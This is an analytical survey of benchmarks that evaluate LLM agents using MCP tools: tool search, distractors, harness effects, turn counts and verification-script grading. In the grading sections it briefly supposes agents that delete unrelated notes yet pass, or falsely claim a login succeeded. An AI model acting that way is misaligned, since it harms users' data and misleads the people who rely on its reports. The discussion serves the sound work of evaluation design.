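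The resulting failure rate doesn't measure how often models would fail in ordinary use, because researchers had already removed many of the tasks that models could do. The best model in MCP-Universe completed fewer than half the tasks, and Luo and colleagues conclude that there is a "substantial gap" between models' general capabilities and their effectiveness in real MCP environments. The result shows that current models (as of 2025) fail at many plausible tasks, but not how often users would run into such tasks.

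LiveMCPBench's validators removed duplicates and weak proposals, but the paper does not describe removing tasks because models had solved them. The best model succeeded on 79% of the tasks, compared with 53% for the best in MCPMark and 44% in MCP-Universe. Task selection may explain part of the difference, but the benchmarks also use different tools, harnesses and graders. To estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, researchers would need a sample of real user requests, including easy ones, and none of the four groups started with such a sample.

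## Finding the right tool among many

The request about Leeds needed three tools on two servers. MCPMark and the main test in MCP-Universe would connect only those two servers. MCP-Bench would add distractor servers. LiveMCPBench would connect none of these servers directly, so the agent would have to search a large collection for a weather tool and a notes tool.

Even an agent with only the servers it needs sees tools it doesn't need. If the notes server also offered `delete_note`, that tool would appear in the list for the Leeds task. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a later benchmark on real servers, therefore defines a distractor as any individual tool that the agent can see but a reference solution doesn't require. By this definition, MCPMark's GitHub tasks have many distractors, because the GitHub server alone offers 94 tools.

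### Adding servers the task does not need

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of extra servers by connecting seven servers to every task, with 94 tools in total. They give three results:

| Model | Domain | Only relevant servers | Seven servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Location navigation | 22.22% (10 of 45 tasks) | 11.11% (5 of 45) |
| GPT-4.1 | Browser automation | 23.08% (9 of 39) | 15.38% (6 of 39) |
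| GPT-4.1 | Financial analysis | 40.00% (16 of 40) | 35.00% (14 of 40) |

Claude Sonnet 4's success rate halved with the extra servers, but the difference is only five tasks. If the extra servers had no effect and five tasks changed outcome by luck, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16. The other two differences are three tasks and two tasks. Performance fell in all three results, which is some evidence that extra servers hurt these models, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

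Luo and colleagues describe the extra servers as unrelated to the tasks, but some servers in the suite overlap. For example, Playwright and the page-fetching server can both retrieve a web page. An agent might therefore choose a server suited to only part of the job, which is a different mistake from being distracted by a 3D-design tool while planning a route.

Wang and colleagues attach ten distractor servers to every MCP-Bench task, which they say adds more than 100 tools. (Ten servers of average size would add about 90, so the number probably varies with the servers chosen.) Because every task includes distractors, readers cannot tell from the main scores how much harder they make the benchmark.

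In Wang and colleagues' tests, models rarely invent tools. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 name a tool they actually have in 100% of their calls, and even the weakest of the 20 models does so in 96%. A real tool can still be a poor choice, so an LLM judge also rates how well the chosen tools suit each subtask, from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scores 0.767 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.352. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scores 0.741 on tasks that need one server and 0.625 on tasks that need several. Every task has ten distractor servers, so the drop probably comes from the tasks themselves.

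### Look-alike tools and mock servers

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which uses live MCP servers, tests whether agents are misled by distractors that have the same name as the right tool but are on a different server. Five models each attempted 350 tasks while the share of these look-alikes among the distractors rose from none to all, and accuracy stayed roughly flat. In the benchmark's standard setting, agents called a tool with the right name on the wrong server in only 108 of 54,000 runs.

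The list in these tests always contained the tools the task needed, so an agent only had to recognise them. The results provide little evidence about whether an agent could have found the tools by searching.

In *MCPAgentBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also mixed the right tools with distractors, but on mock servers. They took the names, descriptions and parameters of real MCP tools and had a language model write simple functions to stand in for the services. Experts then corrected the code. The benchmark has 178 tasks and 141 servers with one tool each. In the main experiment, the agent receives a list of 20 tools for each task, including the right ones, some unrelated to the task and some easily confused with the right ones.

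A run passes only if its calls match a single accepted solution. The arguments must match too, unless several values would be valid. On everyday tasks that need one tool, the 11 models pass 91% of the time on average, so they must pick the right tool out of 20 at least that often. When a task needs two tools in sequence, the average falls to 71%. If the two calls were independent and each had a 91% chance of success, both would succeed 83% of the time. The gap between 83% and 71% suggests that connecting the calls is itself difficult, although the two-tool tasks may also be harder in other ways. On professional tasks that need several tools, the average is 35%.

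Liu and colleagues can repeat their test without worrying that a service has changed, but the servers no longer resemble most real ones. When a server has only one tool, an agent never has to distinguish between related tools on it, such as one that searches for museum objects and one that fetches an object by number.

### Searching 527 tools

LiveMCPBench gives the agent just two tools at the start, `route` and `execute`. The agent uses `route` to search the tool collection and `execute` to run a tool it has found. It can search again at any point, such as after an error or when the next part of the task needs a different kind of tool.

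A search query describes the server and the tool separately. For the first half of the Leeds request, an agent might ask for a server that provides "weather information" and a tool to "get the forecast for a city on a given day". It would need a second search for the notes, because a single query for a tool that both checks the weather and edits notes would probably match neither server well.

The search compares meanings rather than exact words. An embedding model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions agree, and a value of 1 means they point the same way. Mo and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model, to summarize each server from its tools. A much smaller embedding model then produced the vectors.

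Each tool gets a score from two similarities, one between the requested server and the server's summary, and one between the requested tool and the tool's description:

score = (server match × tool match) × the larger of the two

Suppose that the weather server matches the query at 0.9, but its forecast tool has a vague description and matches at only 0.4. A travel server and its trip-information tool both match at 0.62. The scores are:

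- forecast tool: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.324
- trip-information tool: 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.238

The search ranks the forecast tool first. If it had multiplied only the two match scores, the trip-information tool would have ranked first, with 0.384 to the forecast tool's 0.36.

Mo and colleagues say that this formula lets the server match dominate when the tool match is weak. But the formula is symmetric in the two matches, so a server match of 0.4 and a tool match of 0.9 would also give 0.324. It favors tools with one very strong match of either kind.

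This helps when a good server has badly described tools, but it can also fill the results with tools from one server. If the weather server had five tools that each matched at 0.4, all five would rank above the trip-information tool. The default search returns only five tools, so the agent would have to search again to see anything from the travel server.

The search can also miss a tool because its description uses different terms from the query. In one LiveMCPBench task, the agent had to convert a YouTube video to MP3. The collection included a suitable downloader, but the search could overlook it because its description referred to extracting audio tracks. Retrieval errors of this kind were the most common type of failure in the Claude runs that Mo and colleagues analysed.

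The students who first solved the tasks used 150 of the 527 tools and 55 of the 70 servers. For the students, the other 377 tools were only distractors, although another agent might use some of them.

### How many results to return

Mo and colleagues changed the search settings and ran the suite again with Claude Sonnet 4:

| Embedding model | Tools returned per search | Success rate | Tasks passed, out of 95 | *p*-value against the default |
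|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 5 (default) | 78.95% | 75 | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1 | 64.21% | 61 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 10 | 78.95% | 75 | 1.00 |
| BGE-M3 | 5 | 76.84% | 73 | 0.84 |

The *p*-values come from McNemar's test, which compares two sets of results on the same tasks. It uses only the tasks whose outcome differed between the two settings and checks whether one setting succeeded on more of them than chance would explain. A difference as large as the one between one tool and five would arise about 2% of the time if the settings were equally good. The other two comparisons show no clear difference.

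If each search returned only one tool, nearly every search would have to find a tool the agent needs. With the default setting, Claude Sonnet 4 searches about three times per task and uses 2.7 different tools. Three searches can show it up to 15 tools if each returns five, but only three if each returns one.

Mo and colleagues conclude that five results per search is close to the best setting, and that ten adds nothing because the search doesn't find any further useful tools. That is plausible for Claude Sonnet 4, but other models search less. The experiment does not cover Qwen3-32B, which averages only 1.2 searches per task and might benefit more from a longer list of results, or might be confused by one.

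The *p*-value for BGE-M3 can also be used to work out how many tasks changed outcome, which the two success rates don't show. In an exact test, a net difference of two tasks gives 0.84 only if 24 tasks changed outcome, with 13 passing only under the default and 11 only under BGE-M3. That is a quarter of the tasks, even though the overall score barely changed. Some of these changes may come from the embedding model and some from ordinary variation between runs.

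### A full list or a search

The LiveMCPBench experiment compares search methods, but it does not show how the agent would perform if given all 527 tools at once. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares searching for tools with receiving the full list. It tests seven gateways, which are programs that sit between an agent and many MCP servers. Four of them give the agent the complete list of tools. The other three make the agent look for tools by keyword search, by working down through the servers, or by browsing virtual files.

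The main test uses 150 ordinary tasks in customer management, finance and travel, all in simulated environments. To these, Zheng and colleagues added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. The extra tools have the names, descriptions and schemas of real MCP tools, but they run on a mock server that returns an error whenever the agent calls one. These are the average success rates across gateways:

| Model and harness | How the agent gets tools | No extra tools | 1,500 extra tools |
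|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Full list | 75.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Search | 47.5% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | Full list | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | Search | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Full list | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Search | 71.8% | 68.0% |

Adding 1,500 tools to a full list lowers success rates by 4 to 10 percentage points. Having to search for tools lowers GPT-5.1's success rate much more, even when there are no irrelevant tools. With one gateway and the OpenAI harness, GPT-5.1 succeeded on only 23.3% of tasks because it did not follow the search steps and called tools that did not exist. GPT-5.4 reached 86.7% with the same gateway.

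A model that scores low on LiveMCPBench may be able to use the tools well but be poor at searching for them. If the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 is typical, newer models should have much less trouble with the search. But Zheng and colleagues ran each main test only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

The effect on token use is much clearer. With GPT-5.4 and a full list, adding the 1,500 tools raised the average turn from 8,300 tokens to 233,300, or about 150 tokens per tool, sent again on every turn. At the same rate, LiveMCPBench's 527 tools would take up about 79,000 tokens per turn. With a search, the average turn grew only from 9,100 tokens to 12,600. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ToolSandbox, a benchmark that does not use MCP servers. Adding ten distractors, or showing every tool, raised token use more clearly than it lowered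 success.

Zheng and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 74 real tasks from MCP-Universe, again with GPT-5.1. With one full-list gateway, the success rate was 52.3% with 158 extra tools and 54.0% with 358. This could still be consistent with Luo and colleagues' result, because even 158 extra tools is more than the 94 tools in Luo and colleagues' whole test, so a drop caused by the first few dozen would not show up. The two tests also used different models, and Zheng and colleagues removed distractors related to the task's domain, whereas some of MCP-Universe's own servers overlap.

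### Many narrow tools or a few broad ones

The length of a tool list also depends on how a server's developer divides up its functions. One smart-home server might offer separate tools to change a device, read a sensor and create a rule. Another might offer a single tool called `smart_home` that takes the operation as one of its arguments. The agent can do the same things with either server, but it has to choose from a longer list when the tools are separate and fill in more complicated arguments when there is only one.

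*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the same mock servers, which return fixed responses and cover areas such as farming, robotics and home automation. Nine models small enough to run on a single local graphics card attempted 81 tasks three times with each version.

| Tools on the server | Tasks completed | Correct arguments | Runs with no tool call |
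|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models performed best with a list of four tools. When the list had only one tool, agents never called it in more than a quarter of the runs. Agents chose tools most accurately from a list of two, but they completed fewer tasks than with four, since choosing the right tool doesn't help if the agent gives it the wrong arguments.

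Fewer choices are probably not the only reason for the improvement. One task asks the agent to set up a home's night security, which includes locking the doors, turning on the cameras, checking a sensor and creating an alarm rule. The reference solution takes eight calls with the narrow tools but three with the four-tool version, because `set_room_mode` combines several steps. An agent with four tools therefore has fewer opportunities to make a mistake. With two tools or one, the solution takes five calls.

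These results may not carry over to the large models that lead the other benchmarks. The largest model that Paschalides and colleagues tested has 20.9 billion parameters, and two of the nine models produced errors in more than half their runs. Even so, comparing suites by their number of tools is complicated because developers can divide the same functions into more or fewer tools. For example, the developer of MCP-Bench's Medical Calculator server could have replaced its 22 tools with one `calculate` tool that takes the name of the formula as an argument. MCP-Bench would then have 21 fewer tools, but agents could still do every calculation.

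## The program that runs the model

When LiveMCPBench's search, which is part of the harness, misses a suitable tool, the model under test may fail the task. The harness also decides how much of a long result the model receives, how many turns it can take, and what ends a run. Luo and colleagues' evaluation function, *E*(*m*, *a*, *τ*), reflects this by depending on both the model *m* and the agent architecture *a*. A success rate therefore measures a model and a harness together, even when a results table lists only the model.

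### How the four loops work

MCP-Universe's main test uses ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a common way to run agents. The model writes a thought about what it has seen so far, then chooses an action based on that thought. The harness runs the action and shows the model the result. For the Leeds request, the first thought might be that the forecast needs a date, and the first action would be a call to `get_forecast`.

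A prompt tells the model to follow this pattern, and one of the 16 models, GPT-OSS-120B, could not. Luo and colleagues instead ran it with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents. Its success rate of 11.26% is the lowest in the main results, but the other 15 models ran in a different harness.

LiveMCPBench's agent also follows ReAct, but its only actions are to search for tools, run one or answer the user. Since failed searches were the most common error in Claude's runs, a better search could raise Claude's score without any change to Claude.

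MCP-Bench separates planning from answering. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues give works as follows:

1. The harness gives the model the request and starts an empty record of the run.
2. The model plans the next tool calls and signals whether it wants another round afterwards.
3. The harness runs the planned calls.
4. A compression step reduces the results to a short summary.
5. The harness adds the plan and the summary to the record and updates what the model will see next.
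6. If the model asked for another round, the harness returns to step 2, for up to 20 rounds.
7. The agent writes the final answer from the request and the record.

The compression step prevents very long tool outputs from filling the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). But the agent cannot use anything the summary leaves out. If a summary of the notes search kept only the fact that a note about Amina exists, the agent would lose the identifier `n-417` and have to search again.

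The order of the steps also matters because the model sends its stop signal along with a plan, before it has seen the plan's results. If the last call then fails, the model cannot correct the mistake. It can guard against this by continuing for one more round to check the results.

MCPMark's loop is the simplest. The harness converts the tools into OpenAI's function-calling format and sends them to the model through its provider's official interface. The model calls tools and reads the results until it writes a response with no tool call, which ends the run. The harness also stops any run after 100 turns or 3,600 seconds.

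The average run takes 16.2 turns, so the 100-turn limit rarely matters for a typical task. Slow models are more likely to reach the time limit. A run can use all 100 turns only if they average 36 seconds or less, including tool time. A model that takes several minutes to produce each call could run out of time after about 20 turns.

The stopping rule can also end a run early. A run ends if the model writes "I will now update the page" without making the tool call, or if it asks the user a question.

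Wu and colleagues deliberately kept the harness basic. They left out optimisations that a commercial product might need, so that the scores would reflect the models' own abilities and the harness would not favour any of them. This makes the conditions more equal, but a basic harness still suits some models better than others, because a model that handles long, cluttered conversations well has less need of the missing optimisations. The harness also has a separate path for certain models, such as Claude with extended thinking, so the conditions are not quite identical.

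### The same model in two harnesses

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of the harness by running two models in two harnesses each. Claude Sonnet 4 used ReAct and Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent. OpenAI's o3 used ReAct and the Agents SDK. They report percentages, from which the numbers of tasks passed can be worked out:

| Domain (tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4, ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4, Cursor | o3, ReAct | o3, Agents SDK |
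|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location navigation (45) | 10 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Repository management (33) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Financial analysis (40) | 22 | 22 | 16 | 24 |
| 3D design (19) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Browser automation (39) | 15 | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| Web searching (55) | 12 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| All (231) | 68 (29.44%) | 61 (26.41%) | 61 (26.41%) | 73 (31.60%) |

(The paper gives 28.89% for the Agents SDK in browser automation, which is not a whole number of tasks out of 39. It is probably a misprint for 28.21%, or 11 tasks, which fits the overall score.)

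*MCP-Universe* claims in its abstract that "enterprise-level agents like Cursor" do no better than standard ReAct. The claim is based only on Cursor, tested with one model. In the paper's other comparison of an "enterprise-level" framework with ReAct, the Agents SDK beat ReAct by 12 tasks, which contradicts the claim.

Cursor's lower score than ReAct's comes entirely from web search, where it passed eight fewer tasks. Across the other five domains, it passed one more (57 against 56). Luo and colleagues suggest that Cursor used its own internal tools for the web-search tasks instead of the benchmark's servers. Because the scripts check the answer and not the tool that found it, this would lower Cursor's score only if its tools found less than the benchmark's Google Search and page-fetching servers. In that case, the web-search result would reflect the difference in search tools more than the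 difference between two ways of running an agent.

Eight of the Agents SDK's 12 extra passes are in financial analysis. The reason is unclear. One possibility, which is only a guess, is that the SDK helped o3 format its answers and so turned some failures into passes. With ReAct, o3 passed only 73.50% of the checks on answer format, compared with 98.29% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The choice of harness changes which of the two models passes more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 leads o3 by seven tasks when both use ReAct, but o3 with the Agents SDK passes more tasks than Claude does in either harness. o3's gain of 12 tasks, some of which may be luck, equals the gap between third and seventh place in the main results.

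Zheng and colleagues' tests suggest that a model does not always do best in its own maker's harness, since GPT-5.1 did better with OpenClaw than with OpenAI's Agents SDK. Additions to a harness do not reliably help either. Luo and colleagues added a summariser and a phase for exploring the tools, and both had mixed results.

### Writing a program instead of making single calls

All four loops return to the model after each call or small group of calls. An alternative is for the model to write a program that makes the calls itself. For the Leeds request, the program might look like this:

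```python
forecast = get_forecast(location="Leeds", date="2026-10-10")
note_id = find_notes(query="Amina")[0]
append_to_note(id=note_id, text="Saturday: " + forecast)
```

The identifier passes from one function to the next without going through the model, so the model cannot miscopy it. But the model has to decide what to do before it sees any results. If the search found two notes about Amina, this program would edit the first one, whichever walk it was about. An agent that made the calls one at a time could read both notes and choose which to edit.

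*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on part of MCP-Bench. The study used ten of the benchmark's 28 servers, including Wikipedia, Reddit, Unit Converter and Scientific Computing, with two single-server tasks for each. It added ten tasks that need two servers and four that need three, for a total of 34. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted every task with both agents, and three LLM judges based on GPT-4o scored the runs.

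The code-writing agent first looks through the available servers and loads only the tool definitions it needs. It then writes a program that runs in an isolated environment, and the model checks whether the result answers the request. If the program fails, the model receives the error and writes a new version, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The code-writing agent used fewer tokens and less time on average with all three models. The token savings were larger on tasks with two or three servers, where the other agent must carry more tool descriptions and intermediate results from turn to turn. However, the code-writing agent had more unusually slow runs, mainly because it sometimes spent a long time looking for tools.

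The two agents completed tasks about equally well in most settings. The agent that wrote code did slightly better on some single-server tasks, possibly because it had fewer intermediate steps where it could make a mistake. It did worse on some three-server tasks, typically because its program left out something like a conditional branch. The agent that made single calls could notice such a problem along the way and recover. There were only four three-server tasks, so this is weak evidence that code is worse for complicated jobs in general.

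The kind of task seems to matter more than the number of servers. Felendler and colleagues found that code suits calculations, unit conversions and tasks where one result leads to many independent calls, because a program can loop over the calls and combine their results. Single calls sometimes worked better for Wikipedia and Reddit, where the agent has to read a text before deciding what to look for next.

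The experiment changes two things at once, however. The code-writing agent makes its calls from a program and loads tool definitions only when it needs them, while the other agent has all the definitions in its context from the start. An agent that searched for its tools and then called them one at a time, as in LiveMCPBench, would probably still save some tokens. The study therefore shows that the two changes together save tokens, but not how much of the saving comes from writing code.

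All three models are also fairly old, and newer ones may be better at planning a whole program in advance. Running code that a model has just written creates security risks, and much of the paper is about attacks that exploit them.

### What counts as a turn

Felendler and colleagues also report far fewer turns for the code-writing agent, partly because they count turns differently for the two agents. A turn for the single-call agent is one tool call and the reasoning after it, while a turn for the code-writing agent is one run of a program, however many tools the program calls. The single-call agent often took dozens of turns, more than MCP-Bench's limit of 20 rounds, presumably because one round can include several calls.

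The Leeds request shows how much the definition matters:

| What is counted | Count for the Leeds request |
|---|---|
| Responses from the model | 4 |
| Planning rounds in MCP-Bench | 2, if the model asks for the forecast and the note together |
| Tool calls | 3 |
| Messages in LiveMCPBench, including two searches for tools | 13 |
| Program runs | 1 |

MCPMark appears to count each model response as a turn. Qwen3-Max, for example, averages 23.85 turns and 23.02 tool calls, about what one would expect if it makes one call per turn and then writes a final response without a call. Across all models, the average is 16.2 turns and 17.4 calls, so some models must often make several calls in one turn.

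Wu and colleagues list LiveMCPBench at 3.2 turns, while Mo and colleagues report 8 to 26 steps. The first version of the LiveMCPBench paper seems to explain the difference. It gives figures for steps, different tools used, tool executions and searches for each of ten models. Tool executions average 3.20 across the ten models, so the 3.2 "turns" are almost certainly tool executions, which leave out searches and the final response.

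The steps, which Mo and colleagues describe as dialogue turns, appear to be messages. For all ten models, the number of steps is twice the number of executions and searches combined, plus two or three. This would follow if each call, each result, the system prompt, the user's request and the final answer all counted as separate messages. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averages 5.59 executions and 2.98 searches. Doubling their sum and adding three gives 20.14, close to the 20.09 steps in the paper.

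If LiveMCPBench's agents made one call per response, they averaged about 6.2 turns by MCPMark's definition (3.2 executions, 2.0 searches and a final response). That is nearly twice the figure in Wu and colleagues' comparison but well below MCPMark's average of 16.2.

The figure of 6.8 turns for MCP-Universe matches the average number of steps across the 15 models that used ReAct, but Luo and colleagues counted steps only for successful tasks. Even GPT-5, the best model, failed more than half the tasks, so the average leaves out most runs. Failed runs may well be longer, since Wu and colleagues found that failures in MCPMark often involve repetitive or aimless calls.

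MCPMark's tasks probably take more work than those in the other two suites, but turn counts are a poor measure of how much more, because they also depend on how soon a model stops. On the same LiveMCPBench tasks, DeepSeek-V3 ran 1.3 tools per task and succeeded on 42% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 ran 5.6 and succeeded on 79%. A low average can therefore mean that the models stopped too early rather than that the tasks were short.

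## Grading with verification scripts

When a run ends, MCP-Universe and MCPMark use code to decide whether it passed. The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If the task leaves something behind, such as an edited note, the code can inspect that instead. For the Leeds request, suppose that the weather server reads from a stored forecast, so the right answer never changes. The harness copies all the notes before and after the run, and a verification script compares the two copies:

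```python
def verify(before, after):
    old = before["n-417"]
    new = after.get("n-417", "")
    if not new.startswith(old):
        return False          # the agent changed or deleted the existing text
    added = new[len(old):]
    return "rain" in added and "12 °C" in added
```

This script costs almost nothing to run and always returns the same result for the same notes. But its author had to decide details that the request left open. An agent that adds "wet after 2 pm, up to 12 degrees" fails, although the user would probably be satisfied. An agent that mentions the rain but not the temperature also fails. An agent that adds "No rain, 12 °C" passes, and so does one that updates Amina's note correctly and then deletes all the others.

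### Three kinds of check

Luo and colleagues wrote 84 evaluators for MCP-Universe, each of which checks a particular kind of requirement:

- 4 format evaluators check whether the answer follows the instructions about its form.
- 32 static evaluators check things that do not change over time, such as a past share price or the number of cities on a planned route.
- 48 dynamic evaluators look up the current answer when they grade the run. They cover flight prices, the weather and counts of open issues on GitHub.

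Tasks can share evaluators, and a single task can need several. The published pass rates are consistent with 117 format checks, 365 static checks and 285 dynamic checks, or 767 in all, an average of 3.3 per task. A run apparently succeeds only if it passes every check for its task.

A script can grade some tasks without a stored answer. In one navigation task, the agent must plan two different driving routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco, each through exactly three cities, with a stop in Coalinga. Many pairs of routes would qualify, but a script can count the cities and check for Coalinga without a list of them.

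Checking a property this way can also prevent false failures. In a 3D-design task, the agent has to place a camera and point it directly at a pillar. A camera can tilt sideways and still point at the same spot, so infinitely many rotations are correct. A script could accept them all by measuring the angle between the camera's line of sight and the direction of the pillar, whereas comparing the rotation with one stored set of angles would reject nearly all of them.

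Stored answers work only if the question has a single answer, which can be hard to guarantee even for historical facts. One financial task asks for the final value and total percentage return of $25,000 invested in Microsoft shares from January 2023 to January 2025. Yahoo Finance publishes both plain closing prices and prices adjusted for dividends, and Microsoft paid dividends during that period, so the two series give different returns. A script that checks this answer has to use one series or allow a margin wide enough for both. Luo and colleagues had other team members review every evaluator for ambiguity and correctness, which could catch such cases.

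### When the right answer changes

One MCP-Universe task names two GitHub repositories, Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL2. The agent has to fork (copy to the user's account) whichever has fewer open issues, keep its name, and add a link to the other repository at the bottom of its README file. To grade this, code has to:

1. ask GitHub for the current number of open issues in each repository
2. work out which repository has fewer
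3. check that the tester's account contains a fork of that repository with the same name
4. check that the README ends with a link to the other one

The evaluator therefore solves part of the task itself and compares its result with the agent's. Luo and colleagues say such evaluators give stable results at different times. This is an advantage over a stored answer if someone reruns the suite a year later. But the agent and the evaluator still look up the answer at different moments, and it may change in between.

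The risk depends on the task. In the task about the two repositories, the right choice changes only if they swap places. The task about Hugging Face's "diffusers" repositories is more fragile because the agent has to save the exact number of open bug reports for each one. If a developer closes a report after the agent has counted, a correct file becomes wrong. The flight tasks are probably the most fragile. In one, the agent looks on Booking.com for the cheapest direct economy flight from Singapore to Beijing in five days' time, avoiding Daxing airport, and the price could change at any moment.

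If changes happen at random at an average rate of *λ*, the chance of at least one change during a gap of length *t* is

1 − e^(−*λt*)

Suppose that a count of bug reports changes twice a day on average. With ten minutes between the agent's lookup and the check, the chance of a change is about 1.4%. If the researchers finish all the runs first and grade them 12 hours later, it is 63%. For a price that changes once an hour on average, even a ten-minute gap gives a 15% chance. (These rates are invented, but they show why it matters to grade each run immediately.)

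The MCP-Universe results show no obvious sign that changing answers often caused correct runs to fail. Averaged over the 15 models in the published breakdown, the pass rate is 47% for static checks and 48% for dynamic ones. The dynamic rate would probably be lower if such failures were common. This is weak evidence, though, because the two groups of evaluators check different things.

An evaluator could also look up the answer before and after the run and accept either value. For a count, it could accept anything in between. Fewer correct runs would fail, but a wrong answer would occasionally pass. This method would not help if a travel site showed different prices to the agent and the evaluator at the same moment.

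### Wrong form or wrong content

Luo and colleagues report how often each model passed each kind of check. The numbers of failures in this table are worked out from their percentages:

| Model | Format checks passed | Static checks passed | Dynamic checks passed | Format checks failed | Tasks failed, out of 231 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.89% | 61.92% | 65.96% | 13 | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.29% | 61.92% | 54.74% | 2 | 163 |
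| GPT-4.1 | 95.73% | 57.53% | 49.47% | 5 | 189 |
| o3 | 73.50% | 38.63% | 43.16% | 31 | 170 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.10% | 39.18% | 42.46% | 42 | 180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.28% | 45.21% | 30.88% | 57 | 181 |

They conclude that most failures come from wrong content. This is clearly true of Claude Sonnet 4, which failed 163 tasks but only two format checks, so formatting can explain at most two of those failures.

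Formatting matters much more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It failed 57 format checks, which could affect up to 31% of its 181 failed tasks, though many of those answers were probably wrong anyway. If each failed check was in a different task, the model passed 50 of the other 174 tasks, or 29%. At that rate, perfect formatting would have added about 16 passes and raised its success rate from 21.65% to about 29%, almost level with Claude Sonnet 4. This assumes that the 57 tasks were no harder than the rest.

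The two kinds of failure are also hard to separate. If an evaluator cannot read a badly formatted answer, the content checks may fail too, even when the content is right. Conversely, a model may fail the format check only because it gave up halfway and never wrote an answer in the required form.

OpenAI's o3 passed 12 more tasks in the Agents SDK. Better formatting could account for all 12, since o3 failed 31 format checks, but the published results do not show whether it was the cause.

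Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are worse at following strict format instructions. The Gemini models and o3 fit this pattern. But GPT-5 and Grok-4, also reasoning models, passed 88–89% of the format checks, while Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder, which have no separate reasoning phase, passed only 71% and 76%. The differences may depend more on how each company trains its models.

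Whether a format error should fail a run depends on whether a person or a program would use the answer. A person can read the price of a flight in any sentence, but a program that expects the price in a particular field may stop working if the agent writes a sentence instead.

### Checking what the agent leaves behind

MCPMark's scripts mainly check the final state of the environment. Wu and colleagues report an average of 209.8 lines of code per script, or about 26,600 lines for all 127 tasks. A database task in their appendix shows what such a script has to cover.

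The task starts with a PostgreSQL database of employees, with tables for departments, salaries and job titles. The agent has to build a system for tracking projects, with tables for projects, assignments and milestones. It must connect these tables with foreign keys, which prevent a record from referring to another that does not exist. It also has to add indexes, which speed up searches, and some initial rows of data.

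PostgreSQL keeps a catalogue of its own tables, foreign keys and indexes. A script can therefore query the database after the run and check each requirement:

1. Do the new tables exist, with the right columns?
2. Do the foreign keys connect the right tables?
3. Are the indexes there?
4. Do the tables contain the required rows?

Grok Code Fast 1 passed this task. Grok 4 failed because it left out some of the rows and indexes. A person who only glanced at the list of tables could easily overlook a missing index, since the database works without one.

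When a task is to find information, the instructions must require the answer in a form that a script can check. In one file task, the agent collects contact details from several types of documents, saves them in a table, and answers a question about them in another file. Gemini 2.5 Pro created the files but put the wrong content in them, so it would have passed a script that checked only whether the files existed.

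The login task with the Cloudflare check leaves less evidence. The script presumably looks for the success message in the agent's response, which works only if the agent can't guess the wording. In one failed run, Grok 4 entered the username and password but did not get past the Cloudflare check. An agent that fails this way could still claim to have logged in.

Timing can matter for state checks too. In the ESLint task, GitHub runs the new code check only after the agent has set it up and opened a pull request. A script that looked for the result too soon would find nothing, even if the agent had done everything correctly.

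State checks have an important advantage over graders that compare the agent's calls with a reference solution, as MCPAgentBench does, because the agent can reach the right state by any route, including one the task's author did not think of. Researchers can also change the tools or the harness and keep the same tasks. When Wu and colleagues replaced GitHub's official MCP server with one from the company Klavis AI, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on the 23 GitHub tasks, each run four times, rose from 16.3% (15 runs) to 31.5% (29 runs). On Notion, replacing the server raised the rate from 21.4% to 34.8%. These comparisons would have been much harder with a grader that required particular calls, because another company's server may offer different tools. Changing the harness had a similarly large effect. GPT-5 passed 52.6% of the time with MCPMark's simple loop, but only 37.8% with ReAct and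 36.2% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Testing the scripts

MCPMark's experts tested each script on their own completed run and also edited the final state by hand to see whether the script accepted correct outcomes and rejected incorrect ones. In the résumé task, for example, an expert could remove one of three skills from a correct page and check that the script now rejected it.

Wu and colleagues ask experts to include edge cases, presumably such as a page with exactly three skills. If a task is hard to check, experts should ask the agent to revise it. The agent that creates the tasks is also instructed to avoid open-ended outcomes. The grading method therefore limits which tasks can enter the suite.

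This testing is good at catching mistakes that the expert can imagine. Someone who expects a bulleted list of skills will probably test lists with two, three and four bullets, but may not think of an agent that writes three skills on one line, separated by commas. If the script counts bullets, it will find only one skill.

The models' runs also help to test the scripts. GPT-5 passed each of the 21 PostgreSQL tasks at least once in four attempts, so all of those scripts can be satisfied. Wu and colleagues' extra checks on unsolved tasks help to find scripts that reject everything, but they can miss a script that rejects only some correct results. If one model happens to use the form that the script's author expected, the task looks difficult rather than faulty.

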